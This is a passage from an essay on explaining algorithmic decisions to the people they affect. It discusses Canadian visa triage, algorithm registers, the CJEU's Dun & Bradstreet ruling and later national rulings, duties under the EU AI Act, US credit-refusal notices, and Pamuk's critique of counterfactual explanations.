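To find out what applicants understood, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. About 5 percent were about visitor visas. One person described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stopover and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. He was refused, according to the letter, because his assets and financial situation were insufficient, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times or asked whether an American visa would speed up the process. Das and colleagues conclude that the system is interpretable to the institution but not to applicants, who have to guess at its criteria from one another's experiences.

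That conclusion seems right, although the posts are weak evidence for it. Five percent of them is only about 160, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as representative. A more serious problem is that officers make all the refusals, so a complaint about a refusal letter mostly concerns an officer's judgement. The traveller might not have learned from a published decision tree how much money was enough. Applicants could have learned from it why some cases move faster than others, which matters to people planning a wedding or hoping to have their parents with them for a birth. In the assessment, the department rated the system's impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

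Retraining makes guessing from other people's cases even less reliable. One applicant reported waiting 270 days for a decision, long enough for about three rounds of retraining at the recommended rate. Advice from someone who applied a year ago may be based on a version of the model the department no longer uses.

The Canadian system may satisfy several definitions of transparency for people inside the department. An engineer can probably simulate the decision tree, and an auditor with access to the logs can trace its decisions. An applicant can do neither, so using an explainable model mainly helps people who are allowed to see it.

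### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish registers that describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard serves a similar purpose. Chappidi and colleagues' terms distinguish records about systems, which registers contain, from records produced by the systems themselves. If the lender had an entry, it might give the system's purpose, the four inputs, the officer's role and an address for complaints. The rejected applicant could learn from it that the lender considers her debt, but not what debt figure it used for her or what the decision would have been with a lower one.

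Das and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that registers and impact assessments often put completeness, consistency and machine-readability ahead of detail about context. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for covering only a limited number of systems, and warned that such projects encourage "ethics theater". Both criticisms are plausible, but neither shows what people learn from a register entry. A researcher could study that by showing entries to people affected by the listed systems and asking them what had happened in their own cases.

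Registers may still help people get more specific records. A person who doesn't know that an algorithm assessed her is unlikely to ask for its log, and a journalist has to know that a system exists to ask how often officers override it.

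## What courts and legislators require an explanation to contain

In the EU, a person's legal right to find out why an algorithm assessed her badly comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it makes fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract.

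### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns a customer known as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK her score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand the score. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city decided that the company had complied, even though the company had told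 her nothing new.

CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna noticed a contradiction. The information she had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The Vienna court thought that only an expert could work out what the company had to disclose. The expert it appointed listed four items as a minimum:

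- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had given CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

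CK could have recalculated her score from the four items if the arithmetic was manageable, which is simulatability in Lipton's sense. She could also have seen from the intervals which changes made no difference. For example, if a company gives every income between 30 and 39 the same value, a raise from 30 to 35 does not change the score.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to obtain a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The court did not rule on each item in the expert's list. According to paragraph 55 of the judgment, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding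 the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must describe the calculation that was used, not just a plausible one. In paragraph 65, the judges told Dun & Bradstreet that if the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one it had described to CK, it had to explain the difference.

Paragraph 59 bears on simulatability. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They objected only to the "mere communication" of a formula, so a company may still include one with a clearer explanation. Their reasoning also does not rule out using a simple rule as the explanation. The lender in our example could state its three thresholds in one sentence, and it would be strange to reject that sentence as unintelligible just because it is also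 the algorithm.

Under the same paragraph, a log of steps is not enough, which counts against treating traceability as the legal standard. But a company can hardly comply without records. CK was refused in 2019 or earlier, so by 2025 Dun & Bradstreet could describe the method it had actually used only if it still knew what it was. Paragraph 61 also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complex the processing. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the court, adds that they should understand how the company used the data.

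Paragraph 62 comes closest to the causal definition. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result as sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This is a counterfactual explanation, but "could" leaves the national court to decide whether it is enough. The paragraph also does not mention combinations of changes. The lender could truthfully tell the rejected applicant that no single change would have made a difference, and she might conclude that she had no way to get the loan.

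### Trade secrets and checks on accuracy

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

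*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, calls this a first step because consumers still can't get the protected information directly. The procedure does let someone outside the company compare its explanation with its calculations, which CK could not do.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow people to verify it for themselves. In its answer, the CJEU distinguished data from explanations. CK can use her general right of access, which Article 15 grants separately, to check whether the company's data about her are correct. This would reveal a mistyped debt, which counterfactuals usually miss. The judges did not say that she must be able to test the explanation itself.

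The court's adviser, Advocate General Richard de la Tour, had recommended requiring more. According to AlgoSoc (2024), a research programme on algorithms in society, he said people should be able to verify objectively the "consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. AlgoSoc found this hard to reconcile with his demand for short, simple explanations, and expected that it might push companies towards simpler models. He had also suggested showing people anonymised examples of similar cases, but these are not linked to the decision in question. The judgment adopts his view that there is a genuine right to an explanation but leaves out his test of a causal link. CK's experience suggests the test was worth having, because she found out that something was wrong only when a good rating and a refusal contradicted each other, and someone given a more convincing false explanation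 would have had no reason to sue.

### What national courts made of the ruling

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves national courts to decide the dispute. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the financial services industry in writing that general descriptions of scoring would probably not be enough. That September, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) gave another credit agency, KSV1870, four weeks to provide a customer with full and understandable information.

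A German regional court, LG Bayreuth, issued a more specific order in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). Several banks had refused a woman consumer loans after consulting the credit agency Schufa. The court ordered Schufa to tell her which data it had used for each score and what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items made no difference individually, Schufa had to group them and give the score without the whole group. It also had to pay her €3,000 in damages, partly because it had left her unsure which data counted for or against her.

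The judges based the order on paragraph 62. They thought these figures would help the woman avoid behaviour that lowered her score, whereas a formula would be useless to her but very useful to anyone interested in Schufa's trade secrets. That is an argument from recourse, although the CJEU had said the right is mainly for contesting decisions. The order should help with both, because Schufa has to report on every item it used, including any embarrassing ones.

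In effect, the court ordered Schufa to calculate a measure of influence, and its rule about groups addresses a familiar weakness of such measures. Suppose either of two unpaid bills is enough to reduce a score from 95 to 80. Leaving out one bill doesn't change the score, so each seems harmless, but leaving out both raises it by 15 points. The rule would not help the rejected loan applicant in the same way, because income and debt are different kinds of data, so Schufa would not have to group them.

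The order also covers the score, not the bank's decision. A woman who learns that her score would have been 95 without the unpaid bills still doesn't know whether 95 would have got her the loan. Schufa may not know either, because each bank decides how to use the score.

Courts disagree about when a person has the right to such an explanation. In 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank or other company relies heavily on it. The Bayreuth court presumed that companies that pay for Schufa's scores rely on them unless Schufa proves otherwise. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), is stricter. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring, and a lower court dismissed the agency's complaint because companies use such scores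 to decide whether to deal with someone. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that the score had led to a particular decision that affected him.

OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a preliminary order from a German appeal court, also takes a narrow view of automated decisions. It does not count producing a score and passing it on as an automated decision if someone else then exercises independent judgement. That is reasonable when a bank officer really considers the application, but much less so when the officer always follows the score.

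The Austrian approach makes Article 15(1)(h) of little use to someone who has not yet applied for anything, such as the student who wants to know how to qualify for a government job. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to provide information about the logic of automated decisions without being asked, but at that stage this information can only be general.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

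The EU's AI Act adds two duties to explain, only one of which benefits the people affected by a system's decisions. Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it properly. If a lender buys a credit model, for example, the seller must give the lender instructions, but Article 13 gives loan applicants no right to information.

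Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose rejection an officer had confirmed.

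"Main elements" is vague. A lender might satisfy it by naming low income as the main factor, without saying what income would have been enough. An explanation of the system's role would at least tell the applicant whether to complain about the model or the officer.

The two articles take effect on different dates. The European Union postponed Article 13 along with the duty to keep logs, to December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

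Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use Article 86 against the lender before then. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses and that legislators chose not to postpone her right to an explanation.

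### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

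The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against her. The rejected applicant might therefore receive a notice that lists her income, her debt and her length of employment. All three are causes of the rejection, so the notice gives her part of a causal explanation. But the lender need not disclose the thresholds or tell her that she must change her income and one of the other two. The notice gives her even less help in simulating the rule.

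Lenders that use scoring systems also have some choice over which reasons count as principal. Under the commentary, they can cite the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below either the average applicant or those who only just qualified. These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, much as Shapley scores depend on the comparison applicant.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in its guidance Circular 2022-03 that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew the circular and 66 other documents in May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the withdrawn documents included several on credit refusals based on AI or complex models.

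The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender with an unreadable model still has to give reasons. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the bureau did not criticise the content of the documents and described the withdrawal as a pause in their use while it reviewed each one. America's Credit Unions, in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". In practice, lenders can no longer cite, or be confronted with, current bureau guidance that complexity is no excuse. The CJEU took much the same position for Europe in paragraph 61 of its ruling, which remains in force.

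The table shows how each duty might apply to the rejected loan if the lender used a trained model that behaved like its three-threshold rule.

| Duty | Who explains to whom | Decisions covered | What the explanation might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible to the applicant | Fully automated, with significant effects | "We used your income, debt and years in the job. With an income of 40 and a debt of 9, you would have got the loan." |
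| AI Act, Article 13 | The model's seller to the lender | None in particular | A manual on how to interpret the model's output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender to the applicant | Based on a high-risk system's output, even if an officer decides | "The model recommended rejection, mainly because of your income, and an officer agreed." |
| US principal reasons | The lender to the applicant | Any refusal of credit | "Income, existing debt, length of employment." |

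Only the GDPR explanation in the table lets her see what would have reversed the decision, and the CJEU did not say that every explanation must do this.

### Pamuk's objection to counterfactuals and disclosure

In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Pamuk doubts that explanations of this kind give people much power over the institutions that judge them. She writes about governments, but much of her argument also applies to banks.

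Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but objects that they have to take it on authority, since they learn neither the reasons behind it nor how reliable the system is. Whoever chooses among the possible counterfactuals also gains influence over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child protection algorithm that tells parents how to get their child back, for example by giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. If they complied, their behaviour would fit the algorithm's patterns better, which would make the system harder to reform.

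Disclosure creates a different dependence, on experts, because most people can't interpret a model's parameters or a chart of influence scores. Officials often don't understand their systems either and hire outside specialists, sometimes from the company that built the system. These unelected specialists can choose what to emphasise and what to leave out. Pamuk uses the AI Act as her example of a disclosure regime. She describes Article 13 as a duty on deployers, but deployers receive the information under it. Correcting this mistake arguably strengthens her case, because the public is even further from the information than she suggests.

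CK's case supports her point about experts, because a court had to appoint one just to determine what information a customer should receive about a €10 phone contract. The CJEU's requirement that explanations be intelligible addresses part of the problem, but customers still depend on the company to simplify the explanation honestly.

The objection to counterfactuals is strongest when an institution chooses the one or two it offers. It is much weaker if people can test their own changes, as Huang and Grote propose, or if a court requires a figure for every item, as in Bayreuth. But even if the parents learned exactly which changes would bring their child home, they would still have reason to complain that they had no say in whether those changes were fair to ask for.

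Pamuk argues instead that officials owe the public a justification of the whole system. They would have to defend what it optimises and how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that citizens can argue about. She applies this to an American policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it flags. A list of the phrases the software weighs most heavily might explain why one student lost her visa, but it would not settle whether the government should revoke visas in this way.

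Such a justification would not replace an individual explanation. If the government revokes a student's visa because the software confused her with someone else, she needs to know which posts it attributed to her, however good the public debate about the policy was. Pamuk considers transparency insufficient by itself, but she does not reject it.
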